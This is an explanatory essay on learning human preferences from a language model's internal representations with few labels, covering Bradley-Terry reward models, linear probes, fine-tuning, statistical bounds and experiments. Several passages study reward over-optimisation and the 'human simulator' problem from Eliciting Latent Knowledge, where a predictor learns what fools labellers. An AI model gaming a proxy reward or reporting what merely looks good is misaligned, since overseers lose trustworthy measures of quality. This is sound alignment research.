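# Learning Human Preferences from Few Labels Using a Trained Model's Internal Representations

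## How a preference predictor is built on a trained model

A preference predictor is a function that takes a prompt and two candidate answers and predicts which answer people would prefer. Developers of language models use these predictors to reward a model during training for answers that score well, and to pick one answer out of several. Fitting a predictor usually takes tens or hundreds of thousands of preference labels, each recording which of two answers a person, or a stand-in for a person, judged better. But a language model trained on a large body of text already represents much about the texts people judge, so a predictor fitted to its internal representations might need only a few hundred labels, or a few dozen.

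Ordinary labels are fairly cheap. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project on curating preference data, each annotated pair cost $0.10 to $0.70 and took ten seconds to five minutes, though the team produced only 2,000 to 3,000 pairs a week over nine months. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) estimates the cost of a crowdworker's label at $1.30 to $1.55, based on the labour costs of an earlier collection. Experts cost much more. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) lists advertised rates of up to $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys and $170 for specialists in condensed matter physics. At the attorney's rate, a five-minute comparison costs about $33, and 10,000 of them cost about $333,000. For a small community or one person, a larger budget doesn't help much, because there are few people to ask and each will answer a limited number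 of questions.

Labels cost less when another language model does the judging. Banerjee and colleagues produced synthetic examples for one or two cents each, and at every budget up to $1,000 these worked at least as well as human data bought for the same money. But the labels then reflect the judging model's preferences. In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, Galatolo and Beloucif (2026) had Qwen 3 14B label pairs from existing datasets. It matched 89.9% of the labels in Nectar and 71.2% of those in UltraFeedback, two datasets labeled by GPT-4. It matched only 47.2% in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of conversations in which people picked the better of two replies, which is slightly worse than chance. Noise in HH-RLHF explains part of that gap, but a model's labels are still no substitute for asking the people whose preferences are at stake.

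### Hidden states

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector of numbers for every token, called the hidden state or activation. This vector has 2,048 entries in some models with about two billion parameters and 4,096 in many with about eight billion. In the usual design, a token's hidden state can depend only on that token and the ones before it. Most preference predictors use the hidden state at the last token because only that one can reflect the whole answer.

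The builder has to choose which layer and token positions to read. Galatolo and Beloucif got their best accuracy from middle-to-late layers, and by default they use the three layers just past the middle (the seventh, eighth and ninth of sixteen). They found no difference between using the last token, the average over the answer's tokens or the maximum. When they included the prompt in the average, chosen and rejected answers were no longer distinguishable. A default choice of layers helps somewhat when labels are scarce, because comparing layers would use up some of them.

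The choice between a pretrained model and a tuned one also matters. On standard preference datasets, Galatolo and Beloucif found that the average internal states for chosen and rejected answers were up to 40% further apart after instruction tuning and preference training. They also tested PRISM, a dataset that records each annotator's background. When they grouped its conversations by location and age, the two averages were distinct in the pretrained model but close together or merged in the tuned one. These distances were measured in small models and don't show that tuning makes predictions less accurate. Still, someone collecting minority judgements should not assume that the most heavily tuned version of a model is the best one to build on.

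A preference predictor requires only that one can predict human preferences from a model's hidden states. The model doesn't have to act on that information. *Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) gives evidence that such prediction is possible and that editing the hidden states changes the model's verdict. It treats whether the model relied on the information when it reached its verdict as a separate claim, and gives no evidence for it.

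### From comparisons to scores

A preference dataset is a list of triples, each containing a prompt, the preferred answer and the rejected one. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) justifies collecting comparisons on the grounds that people can usually choose between two answers more easily than they can write a good one. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against treating these judgements as ground truth, because annotators make them under instructions, in a cultural setting and often in a hurry, and two reasonable annotators may disagree.

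The standard way to turn comparisons into scores is the Bradley-Terry model. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets it out, each item has a latent strength p greater than zero, and the probability that a judge prefers a to b is p(a) / (p(a) + p(b)). Writing each strength as the exponential of a score r, which may be any number, gives

P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

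Suppose answer a scores 2.5 and answer b scores 1.5. The gap is 1, and 1 / (1 + e^(−1)) is 0.73, so the model predicts that 73% of judgements will favour a. A gap of 0 gives 50% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. The predictions depend only on the gaps, so a single score has no meaning by itself, and adding ten points to every score would not change the predictions.

To fit the predictor, one chooses the score function that makes the observed choices most probable, by minimising the average of −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). A pair with equal scores adds 0.69 to the total. If the chosen response scores 1 higher, the pair adds 0.31, and if it scores 1 lower, the pair adds 1.31, so confident mistakes add the most.

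The classical Bradley-Terry model ranks items that are compared repeatedly, such as chess players, by estimating a separate strength for each. Most answers from a language model, however, appear in only one comparison. Sun and van der Schaar therefore describe modern reward modelling as Bradley-Terry regression, in which the score is a function of the answer's representation. Using the hidden state as this representation means that a label on one answer helps predict the score of another answer with a similar state. Without some such link, a few hundred labels would cover only a few hundred pairs.

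A single score cannot express every pattern of preference. If people prefer a to b, b to c and c to a, no scores for a, b and c can match all three preferences. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) gives examples of such cycles from UltraFeedback. Every construction below has this limit.

### What the labels are allowed to change

The smallest preference predictor is a linear probe on a frozen model, where only a vector w is fit to the labels. The probe scores answer y to prompt x as r(x, y) = w · h(x, y), where h(x, y) is the hidden state the model computes for x followed by y. Because the hidden states never change, one can compute and store them once, then refit the probe in seconds.

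A reward model starts with the same arithmetic. In *Probing Preference Representations*, Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025) write its score as the last layer's state at the end token times a single-column matrix, called the reward head. But training normally adjusts the underlying model as well as the head, so the hidden states also change to fit the labels.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) limits that movement. It freezes each original weight matrix and adds the product of two thin, trainable matrices. A square matrix with 4,096 rows has 16.8 million entries, while the two thin matrices added at rank 8 have 65,536 in total. The counts below are for a model with about 8 billion parameters, 32 layers and 4,096-dimensional states, with LoRA applied to two such square matrices per layer.

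| Construction | What the labels change | Numbers fitted |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, frozen model | One weight per entry of the hidden state | About 4,000 |
| Reward head with LoRA, rank 8 | The head and the added thin matrices | About 4.2 million |
| Reward head with full fine-tuning | The head and every weight in the model | About 8 billion |

In one intermediate case, *Reusing Embeddings* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2025) trains a small three-layer network with fewer than 600,000 parameters on frozen 2,048-dimensional hidden states. Training on 10,000 examples and evaluating on 4,000 took 28 seconds on a CPU, compared with 79 minutes on a GPU for a two-billion-parameter reward model with rank-8 LoRA. Scoring also takes less compute, because the predictor uses hidden states the model already produces as it writes and needs no second large model to score the answers. Another variant learns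 a set of reward features from many people and then fits only a short list of weights for each new person.

Unlike a probe, fine-tuning can add a feature that the frozen model's internal state lacks, or simplify the way an existing feature is encoded. But fine-tuning can adjust billions of parameters, and with only a few hundred labels, many different parameter settings fit every label perfectly yet give different predictions for new cases. In *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes*, Maiya, Liu and colleagues (2025) report probes that do well with a modest number of labels, but they expect fine-tuning to overtake the probes once labels are plentiful.

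Fine-tuning can also make a model lose information about some qualities of an answer. Huo and colleagues froze finished reward models and trained small classifiers on their hidden states to detect six such qualities. For UltraRM-13B, a reward model from 2023, the classifier told helpful answers from unhelpful ones 74.5% of the time, against 61.3% for Llama 2 13B Chat, a general model of the same family and size. For harmlessness, the general model did better, with 78.1% against 54.5% for the reward model. The comparison is loose because the two models differ in more than reward training, but it suggests that a reward model tuned to one set of judgements may be a poor base for predicting another.

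### Scoring single answers or the difference between two

Although the labels come in pairs, the probe can be trained on single answers. Galatolo and Beloucif label each chosen answer 1 and each rejected answer 0, then train the probe to tell the two classes apart. To predict which answer in a new pair is preferred, they score both and take the higher. The alternative is to subtract one answer's hidden state from the other's and fit a logistic regression to the difference.

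Two answers to the same question share its topic, its language and much of its vocabulary, and subtracting one answer's hidden state from the other's is meant to remove what they share. Maiya and colleagues model each hidden state as a sum of shared features, features of its own and a remainder, so the shared features cancel in the difference. (They work with contrast pairs, two copies of a prompt that differ only in the answer appended, but the algebra is the same.) A probe trained on single answers must instead find one threshold that separates good answers from bad across questions as different as tax law and baking. It also trains on sound answers labeled as bad because they lost to excellent ones.

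Whether a linear probe is trained on differences between replies or on single replies matters less than it seems, because both kinds of probe rank a pair by the same formula. If w is the probe's weights and h(a) is the model's internal representation of reply a, the difference between two scores, w · h(a) − w · h(b), equals w · (h(a) − h(b)), so anything the two representations share cancels out. Kirin (2026), in *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, compared the two probes on a 2.6-billion-parameter model, using 32,000 HH-RLHF pairs for training and 8,000 for testing. The probe trained on differences picked the preferred reply in 61.5% of pairs and the one trained on single replies in 60.8%, a gap too small to distinguish from zero. When the probe trained on single replies had to label replies one at a time, it was right only 54.9% of the time.

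So with tens of thousands of labels, it hardly matters whether the predictor uses subtraction. It could matter more with a hundred, which is too few for differences in topic to average out, but Kirin's comparison does not cover that case. Subtraction may not always be better, since Sun and van der Schaar report that plain classification of single answers can beat the Bradley-Terry objective when labels are noisy. Subtraction also doesn't always fully cancel the conversation that two replies share. Kirin averaged hidden states over many tokens, so when the replies differ in length, the conversation before them has a different weight in each average.

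### Accuracy, shift and optimisation

Ways of building a preference predictor can be compared fairly only if they have the same label budget, which is the number of preference labels available for fitting. Mukherjee and Sitaram count only human-labelled items in this budget and account for computing and storage separately. Labels used to choose a layer or a penalty should also count, since they cost money too.

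One can ask whether a predictor fitted on a given number of labels matches new labels of the same kind, whether it still does so when the cases change, and whether it stays accurate on answers found by searching for those it scores highly. People often treat these as the same question, but a good result on one is weak evidence about the next.

A predictor's accuracy on similar cases should be compared with human consistency, since people don't always agree with themselves or each other. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated their comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer 68% of the time, or 59% when their first preference had been slight. Agreement between people varies by task. In a study by Banerjee and colleagues, two annotators agreed on 80% of 50 helpfulness comparisons and 60% of 50 comparisons between summaries. Measured agreement also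 depends on how it is counted. For the chatbot benchmark MT-Bench, Maiya and colleagues cite 80% agreement and Mukherjee and Sitaram cite 64.6%, probably because the two counts treat ties differently.

A predictor can match people's preferences more often than two annotators agree with each other. Galatolo and Beloucif nonetheless treat agreement as a ceiling when they compare their probe's 57% to 62% on HH-RLHF with an agreement rate of about 63%. If three quarters of people favour the same answer on every pair, two people chosen at random agree with probability 0.75² + 0.25², or 62.5%, while a predictor that always picks the majority's favourite matches a random person 75% of the time. If people are instead unanimous on a quarter of the pairs and evenly split on the rest, agreement is again 62.5%, but no predictor can do better than 62.5%. An agreement rate of 63% is therefore consistent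 with a true limit anywhere between 63% and about 75%, so a probe at 60% may be close to the limit or far below it.

A preference predictor can match human labels more often than people agree with each other. Mukherjee and Sitaram's probe reached 75.6% on MT-Bench, well above their figure for human agreement. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people judging which of two arguments was more persuasive agreed with each other 56% of the time, and a language model matched their majority vote 72% of the time. *What Users Cannot See* (2026), a study of emotional support, explains that pooling several raters removes their individual quirks, so a model can agree with the pooled judgment more often than the raters agree with each other, which does not make it a better judge than they are.

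Flaws in a test can also inflate measured accuracy. The first version of Kirin's paper reported 95.2% for a small network that read both replies together. The test always presented the preferred reply first, and the network had learned to favour whichever reply came first. When it is scored on both orders, its accuracy is 64.7%. A linear probe's accuracy fell from 84.5% to 61.5%, mainly because the original test had included rows derived from training pairs.

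Even when accuracy is measured properly, a probe may be relying on a shortcut. On LLMBar, a benchmark whose adversarial part makes the worse answer look better on the surface, Mukherjee and Sitaram's probes averaged 84.6%, but always choosing the shorter answer scored 79.9%. After the researchers removed the influence of length and eight other surface features, the probes still reached 68.6%, compared with 50.7% for shuffled labels. Some of the original accuracy therefore came from a pattern in this test set that would reverse wherever people prefer the longer answer.

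A predictor that relies on a shortcut may fail under distribution shift, when the cases it is used on differ from those it was fitted on. The prompts may be new, the answers may come from a stronger model, or the judgements may come from other people. The problem is more serious with few labels, because a few hundred labels seldom include the cases that would expose a shortcut.

When a search or training process tries to raise the learned score, that score becomes a proxy reward. Experimenters check the outcome against a gold reward, which serves as the standard of true quality. The gold reward often comes from another model, because people cannot mark millions of answers. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) used a 13-billion-parameter reward model for this purpose. Sun, Shen and colleagues also used such models to supply training labels, with errors added artificially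 at rates from 5% to about 45%. Conclusions from these experiments apply to people only to the extent that the gold model's scores resemble human judgements.

The simplest form of optimisation is best-of-n selection, which draws n answers from a model and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. Suppose a predictor is excellent except that it badly overrates one answer in 200. This flaw lowers its accuracy on random pairs by at most about one percentage point, which few tests would detect. But among 500 candidates, there is a 92% chance that at least one is overrated, in which case the selection keeps an overrated answer.

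Reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's weights to raise the proxy reward, can exploit the same flaw more thoroughly. Over-optimisation occurs when the proxy reward keeps rising while the gold reward stalls or falls. A predictor's errors can also do damage more slowly, by becoming training data. Galatolo and Beloucif, for example, use their probe to label up to 50,000 further pairs and then train a model on them.

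The usual restraint is a divergence budget, a limit on how far the optimised model, or policy, may move from the one it started as. The distance is measured in nats by KL divergence, which is the average, over the new policy's answers, of the natural logarithm of each answer's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. Sun and van der Schaar describe the common practice of penalising divergence during training, which discourages it without setting a fixed limit. For best-of-n the divergence is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, about 0.2 nats for two candidates and 5.2 for 500. In the example of the overrated answers, a policy that produced only those answers would have diverged by log 200, or 5.3 nats, while a budget of 1 nat would limit their share to about 30%.

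## Theory: how many labels are needed, and what they leave undecided

Suppose a model's hidden states contain everything that matters to people's judgements, and an answer's true score is a weighted sum of the hidden states' entries. Then building a preference predictor only requires estimating the weights, and statistical theory can bound the error that remains after a given number of labels. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) proves such a bound for a linear probe fitted to Bradley-Terry comparisons.

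Let w* be the true weights, ŵ the fitted ones, and x the difference between the hidden states of the two answers in a labelled pair. The probe misjudges that pair's gap in score by (ŵ − w*) · x. With n labels and d weights, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

root-mean-square error on the labelled pairs ≤ C × √((d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n)), where C is a constant.

Halving the error therefore takes four times as many labels. γ is at most 1/4 and shrinks as the range of possible scores widens. It has the form p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the favourite wins. This quantity measures how much one label reveals about the size of a gap. It is 0.25 for a pair that splits people evenly and about 0.05 for a pair that 95% of people judge alike.

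For a probe with 4,096 weights trained on 500 labels, √(d/n) is 2.9. An error that large could make the probe predict a 95% preference for one answer when people are evenly split, so the bound guarantees nothing useful, even before accounting for C and γ. Zhu and colleagues also show that, for some features, no method can choose answers with a loss smaller than a constant times √(d/n), so a better proof would not remove the dependence on d. A better guarantee has to come from an assumption about the hidden states.

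Rankings provide a little more information for the same labeling budget. A judge who ranks four answers supplies six pairs, though these are less informative than six separate labels because they all come from a single reading of the same four answers. OpenAI split rankings into pairs to train InstructGPT, an early model trained on human feedback. Zhu and colleagues prove that, with enough data, fitting each ranking as a whole gives more accurate weights.

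### Coverage and pessimism

The bound limits only the average error on the labelled pairs. It does not limit the error on answers chosen by best-of-n selection or by a policy that always picks the highest-scoring answer.

Suppose three answers, A, B and C, have true scores of 0.5, 0 and −1, and the model has a separate weight for each. Of 500 labels, 499 compare A with B and one compares C with B. C has a 27% chance of winning its only comparison. If it wins, raising C's score always makes the observed labels more probable, so the fit gives C the highest score allowed. The policy then picks C, the worst answer, which scores 1.5 less than A. Another thousand comparisons of A with B would not help. The bound still holds because the error on C affects only one of the 500 labelled pairs.

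Zhu and colleagues construct a case with four answers in which the plain estimate loses at least 0.1 on average, however many labels are collected. In the same case, the loss of a pessimistic version of the estimate shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The pessimistic version scores each answer by the lowest value still consistent with the data. In practice, this means subtracting a margin from the fitted score, and the margin is larger for answers whose features the labelled pairs cover less well. In the three-answer example, with B as the reference point, C's margin is √500 (about 22) times as large as A's, so C's score falls far below A's.

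The guarantee for the pessimistic policy has a coverage condition. Its error bound includes a factor that is small only if the labelled pairs vary along the direction that separates the best answers from the reference point. The labels don't have to cover every bad answer, because the margins guard against choosing the ones they miss. But if no labelled pair contains anything like the best answer, the bound is too large to be useful, and the policy can only be guaranteed to do nearly as well as some other policy that the data do cover.

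Computing such margins is hard for a full neural network. Zhu and colleagues regard the usual penalty on divergence from the starting policy as a rough substitute, because it keeps the policy near answers the data cover. (Bounds that join the number of labels to the divergence budget come up below, with optimisation.)

### Fitting 4,096 weights to 500 labels

500 labels cannot determine 4,096 weights unless the weights are constrained in some way. The 500 difference vectors will almost always be linearly independent, and in that case some set of weights will fit the labels whatever they are, even if they have been shuffled at random. The weights can also change in at least 3,596 independent directions without altering any prediction on the labelled pairs.

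The usual remedy is a ridge penalty, which adds (λ/2) × ‖w‖² to the quantity being minimised and so favours short weight vectors. The fitted vector is then a linear combination of the 500 labelled differences, because any component perpendicular to them would add length without improving the fit. If a new pair's difference is perpendicular to all 500, its gap is 0 and the model predicts 50%.

The penalty also reduces the effective number of weights. The calculation here is separate from Zhu and colleagues' bound, which uses the full d. It comes from penalised least squares, where the algebra is simpler than for a logistic fit. Let s be the variance of the labelled differences along one of their principal directions. The penalty multiplies the fitted weight in that direction by s/(s + λ), and the sum of these factors over all directions is the effective dimension.

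Suppose the differences have variance 1 along 40 directions and 0.001 along the other 4,056, and λ is 0.1. Each strong direction counts as 1/1.1, or 0.91, and each weak one as 0.001/0.101, or 0.0099. The total over all directions is about 77. With 500 labels, √(77/500) is 0.39, compared with 2.9 before. These variances are invented, but Zhu and colleagues expect the features of meaningful prompts and answers to lie near a low-dimensional surface.

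The penalty biases the fitted weights. In this example it removes 9% of a true weight along a strong direction and 99% along a weak one. If people care about a quality that the model represents only faintly, the fitted probe will give it almost no weight. A smaller λ would preserve more of the true weight but raise the effective dimension and therefore the number of labels needed. So 500 labels are enough only if preferences depend mostly on directions in which answers already differ a lot.

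### What fine-tuning does to the features

Fine-tuning can strengthen a faint feature, but it can also make the predictor worse on unfamiliar cases. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) work out why for a network with two linear layers in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*. The lower layer turns an input into features, and the head turns the features into an output.

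Pretraining has supplied good features, but the head starts at random values or at zero, so the first predictions are badly wrong. Gradient descent reduces the error by changing the head and the features together. Every change to the lower layer is a combination of training inputs, so it alters the features only along directions in which those inputs vary and leaves them unchanged along every perpendicular direction. The head is fitted to the altered features, so it predicts poorly when a new kind of input relies on the unaltered ones.

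Suppose, for example, that the pretrained network has one feature, equal to accuracy plus clarity, and that the true score is twice that feature. The training answers are scored and differ only in accuracy.

- A probe sets the head to 2. Clarity then counts correctly too, though it never varied in training.
- Fine-tuning from a head of zero raises the head and the weight on accuracy together. With very small steps it stops when the head is 1.25 and the weight on accuracy is 1.60, since their product is the required 2. The weight on clarity is still 1, so clarity counts for 1.25 when it should count for 2.
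- Fitting the head first and fine-tuning afterwards starts from a head of 2. The error is already zero, so nothing moves.

All three fit the training data perfectly. Kumar and colleagues prove that the fine-tuned network has some error on shifted inputs at every moment of training, so neither smaller steps nor stopping early helps. The probe's advantage depends on the pretrained features being nearly right and the shift being large. When the features are imperfect, fine-tuning can repair them, so it does better on familiar inputs.

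Their experiments used image classifiers, with six training sets and ten tests on shifted images. The average accuracies were as follows.

| Method | Familiar images | Shifted images |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Linear probe | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Head first, then fine-tuning | 85.7% | 68.9% |

The results behind these averages vary widely. After training on sketches, fine-tuned classifiers were 55.5% accurate on photographs, clip art and paintings of the same kinds of object, while probes were 79.7% accurate. On a test set built to resemble the training set closely, fine-tuning was more accurate, at 92.3% against 82.7%. When Kumar and colleagues started from a weaker pretrained model, fine-tuning was also more accurate on shifted images, at 71% against 66%.

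Evidence for the mechanism itself is weaker. In one dataset, fine-tuning moved the features of familiar images by 0.0188 on average and those of shifted images by 0.0167. The features of familiar images moved farther, as predicted, but only slightly, so a real network doesn't separate the two kinds of images as cleanly as the two-layer model does. Fitting the head first cut both movements to less than a tenth of their original size, which supports the remedy more than the exact explanation.

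These results come from training sets ranging from 20,000 images to over a million, so they don't show what happens with few labels. Having few labels should make the problem worse, because fewer examples leave more directions uncovered, until even familiar test cases contain some of those directions. Kumar and colleagues cite a 2019 comparison by Kornblith, Shlens and Le in which probes could beat fine-tuning with very few examples, but fine-tuning did better on all 11 image datasets once there were more than about 30 examples per class.

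*Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (2024) compares frozen and fine-tuned reward models on preference data. With 8,000 labels, a reward model with a frozen base scored 62.2% on familiar comparisons and a fine-tuned one scored 66.1%. On a shifted test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, the frozen model scored 68.8% and the fine-tuned one 65.1%. On a second shifted test, MT-Bench, the two were nearly level at 67.6% and 67.7%. The predicted reversal therefore appeared in one of the two shifted tests. The paper adds that fine-tuning can overtake the frozen model once the dataset is large enough. Its own method, which fine-tunes the model while also training it to keep generating text from the same hidden states, scored higher than both on all three tests (69.0%, 71.9% and 69.8%).

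LoRA alone does not avoid the difficulty. In the standard setup, as *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective* (2024) describes it, one of LoRA's two thin matrices starts at zero, so training begins from the unchanged pretrained model. But if the head is still random, it drives the first updates just as before. Fitting the head first takes almost no compute and is probably worthwhile for anyone fine-tuning a reward model on a small budget. With 500 labels, though, the fitted head will contain the errors described above, and the proof that fitting it first works assumes perfect features and a head already fitted to them.

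### Why a few labels might select the right concept

The argument so far has assumed that the hidden states contain a usable feature for what people value, and *Alignment By Default* (Wentworth, 2020) gives a reason to expect one. A complete physical simulation of some people would contain their values, but nobody could point to the part that encodes them. In trained neural networks, by contrast, concepts such as "tree" often correspond to a single neuron or a simple direction in the hidden states. Wentworth explains this by arguing that "tree" is a natural abstraction, meaning a summary of the information about a thing that is relevant far away from it. A network with limited capacity has to use such summaries to predict anything. If human values are a summary of this kind, a network trained only to predict will contain a simple representation of them, and labels will be needed only to identify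 it.

Picking one concept from a list of candidates takes far fewer labels than estimating thousands of free weights. Suppose the right candidate agrees with 75% of labels and every other candidate agrees with half. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its expected value, about 360 labels are enough to pick the right one out of 4,096 candidates with 95% confidence, and about 540 are enough for a million candidates. The number of labels grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates, as long as the wrong candidates agree with only half the labels.

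Wentworth doesn't think this will probably work. He put the chance that networks trained for prediction contain a simple representation of human values at about 70%. Given such a representation, he put the chance that training on human data ends up using it at 10% to 20%, and the whole path at about 10%. (These are estimates for an AI system ending up with the right goals, which is much more demanding than a probe that predicts choices.)

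He worries mainly that any process for collecting labels measures only a proxy for what people value, so a learner with enough good data will learn the proxy instead. The scheme therefore needs data good enough to identify human values but too poor to reveal how the labelling process departs from them, and he says such data may not exist. He also expects most proxies to be so far from real values that even a little data would reveal the difference, in which case the learner would learn the proxy from the start.

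The replies raise doubts about the concept being labelled as well as the labels. One reviewer of *Alignment By Default* compares labelling to pointing at two power outlets in front of someone who doesn't speak your language. They will guess you mean "power outlets" rather than "places to keep a screwdriver away from" because the first concept is more prominent. But the reviewer sees no equally prominent concept for what people would value after long reflection, and says ten examples wouldn't help him identify it. He says values "as people use the term" are easy to find in a model trained on text, but are messy and contradictory. He thought the 10% estimate was much too high.

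A more favourable reviewer restates the argument in terms of learning theory. Observations are plentiful but labels are scarce, and fewer labels are needed if the rule behind them is short when written using concepts learned from the observations. Some labels are still needed, along with a model of how they relate to people's values. Wentworth replied that he had been misread. He was confident that the things people care about, such as trees, cars and other people, are natural abstractions, but much less confident about values themselves, which vary more between cultures.

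A model may clearly represent accuracy, politeness and length but have no single direction for how a particular group weighs them. A preference predictor would then have to estimate the weights from the labels. The number of labels needed would depend on how many such qualities matter, so the same statistical problem would remain on a smaller scale.

### What the model represents and what a labeller would say

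Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, state the proxy worry more precisely. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond. One network predicts what a camera will show if the system follows a given plan. A small added output, the reporter, uses that network's internal states to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People train the reporter on situations simple enough that they can be sure of the answer.

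Two reporters would pass this training: a direct translator, which reports what the network represents about the diamond, and a human simulator, which predicts what a person watching the footage would believe. Both reporters give the same answer on every example that people label correctly, so they have the same training loss on those examples. Their answers differ only when a plan fakes the footage too well for anyone to notice. If labellers make a predictable mistake in training, the human simulator has the lower loss because it reproduces the mistake.

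The same ambiguity applies to a preference predictor, which can learn either which answer is better or which answer a labeller would choose. A predictor that learns the second is a human simulator, and it is correct as a forecast of people's choices. The ambiguity does harm when someone treats the predictor's score as a measure of quality, especially when a model is trained to raise that score.

Christiano and colleagues test remedies by looking for a conceivable case in which each one fails.

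- **Better-informed labels.** The person who staged the tampering could label the result, since they know what a viewer would miss. But a reporter that simulates a more careful viewer would fit those labels too.
- **Help from AI assistants.** Assistants could explain more of what is going on, but the network may still represent things that they cannot explain at a reasonable cost.
- **A penalty on complexity.** The human simulator needs a whole model of a person, while the direct translator needs only a dictionary between the network's concepts and ours. If the network's concepts are strange enough, however, the dictionary could be the longer of the two.

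In these arguments, one conceivable failure is enough to reject a remedy, so they don't show that failure is likely in practice. But they do show that low training loss isn't enough to determine which reporter one has. Methods that use no labels have the same ambiguity, as the experiments below on unsupervised probes show.

Needing fewer labels means that a larger share of them can be wrong. Christiano and colleagues note that if 10,000 labels are enough to train the honest reporter, training can tolerate any error rate well below one in 10,000. By the same arithmetic, 500 labels would allow an error rate well below 0.2%. Ordinary preference labels contain far more errors than that, although only systematic errors matter, because neither reporter can predict random errors such as a slip of the finger. Christiano and colleagues suggest penalising only answers that a person is confident are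 wrong, and training an AI critic to point out possible mistakes so that labellers can abstain when unsure.

But they warn that a reporter may be biased towards imitating people if it learns quickly because it shares parameters with the underlying network. This applies directly to probes, which need few labels because they reuse the network's computation.

### When two concepts differ on 2% of pairs

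Suppose a model has one direction for "good" and another for "looks good to the labeller", and the two rank 98% of pairs the same way. In the other 2%, one answer has a flaw that a hurried reader would miss. Labels on the 98% cannot distinguish the two directions, no matter how many there are. A random sample of 500 pairs contains about 10 on which the directions disagree. A sample of 50 contains about one, and has a 36% chance of containing none.

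The "good" and "looks good" directions have nearly the same test accuracy. If labels match the truly better answer 75% of the time, the "good" direction scores 75% and the "looks good" direction scores 74%.

The table gives the chance that fitting to the labels gives "good", assuming that the fit gives whichever direction matches more labels, with a coin toss for ties. Each label on an informative pair has a 75% chance of favouring the better answer where labellers usually notice the flaw, and a 25% chance where they are usually fooled by it.

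| Labels | Informative pairs | Labellers usually notice the flaw | The flaw usually fools them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 at random | about 1 | 67% | 33% |
| 500 at random | about 10 | 95% | 5% |
| 5,000 at random | about 100 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |
| 50, all on informative pairs | 50 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |

More labels help only if most labellers notice the flaw. If most miss it, extra labels make the wrong choice more likely, and 50 labels are safer than 500 because they contain too little information to reveal the labellers' blind spot. This is a small example of Wentworth's window. Even with 50 labels, the chance of finding the right direction is only one in three, which is worse than a coin toss.

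Choosing pairs well greatly reduces the number of labels needed. Scoring unlabelled pairs takes little compute, so one could score 2,500 pairs along both the "good" and "looks good" directions and send labellers only the 50 or so that the two rank differently. This requires already having both directions, which one might get by fitting one probe to quick judgements and another to careful ones. Zhu and colleagues suggest labelling the pair whose difference the existing labels cover least, which doesn't require candidate directions. If "good" and "looks good" have equally large activations, the contrast between them has only 2% of the variance of their sum, so it would count as poorly covered. But so would thousands of other low-variance directions that have nothing to do with quality.

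Neither method corrects a labeller who is fooled. In that case, fifty well-chosen pairs produce a confident mistake at a tenth of the usual cost. A different source of labels for the disputed pairs would help, such as an expert with time to check. At the attorney's rate of about $33 for a five-minute comparison, 50 comparisons would cost about $1,700, though five minutes may be too short to catch the flaw. Someone could also plant an error in a good answer and label the pair themselves, but this covers only the flaws that people know how to plant. If no available person can recognise a flaw, labels favour "good" only by accident.

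When the labels include no informative pair, the probe's choice on disputed pairs depends on the prior, meaning whatever the fitting method favours before it sees any labels. A ridge penalty favours the direction with the larger activations. Suppose "looks good" changes the hidden state by 2 units and "good" changes it by 1. The shortest weight vector that gives a gap of 1 on the undisputed pairs has weights of 0.2 for "good" and 0.4 for "looks good". On a disputed pair the gap is then 0.2 − 2 × 0.4 = −0.6, so the probe picks the flawed answer. If the sizes are reversed, the probe picks the better answer by the same margin, and if they are equal, it scores the two answers equally.

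A prior towards simple directions therefore resolves the ambiguity correctly only if quality is the more prominent of the two concepts in the model. Christiano and colleagues hoped that a complexity penalty would at least weigh heavily against the human simulator, because it has to contain a model of a person. But a language model pretrained on human writing has probably already learned a good deal about what people approve of. A probe on its hidden states can use that knowledge by reading a single direction, which makes it no more complex than a probe that reads the quality of the answer.

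## Experiments that hold the number of labels fixed

How many labels a probe needs depends on how a real model arranges its hidden states, so theory can't settle whether a few hundred are enough. Experimenters test this by giving competing methods the same number of labels and comparing the results. Galatolo and Beloucif ran the most direct test for preferences. They fit a linear probe to at most 500 labelled pairs, used it to label about 50,000 more, and then trained the language model on those labels. They conclude that the method lets people adapt a model with 100 times fewer annotations, but their tables support a much smaller reduction.

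### How accurate the probe's labels are

According to the caption of Galatolo and Beloucif's overview figure, the probe was trained on the difference between two answers' hidden states, but in their equations it is fitted to single answers. They also score answers one at a time in an error analysis, where accuracy is 5 to 15 points lower than on pairs. The probe was therefore almost certainly fitted to single answers. This choice may matter more with 500 labels than it did with the 32,000 pairs Kirin used.

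The table shows how often each method's labels matched those in the datasets. It covers only Qwen 3 0.6B because Galatolo and Beloucif didn't train the LoRA classifier on any other model.

| Labelling method | HH-RLHF | Nectar | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, 500 labels | 57.7% | 75.3% | 62.1% |
| LoRA classifier, 500 labels | 56.5% | 85.5% | 57.2% |
| Asking the model, no labels | 49.6% | 49.8% | 50.2% |

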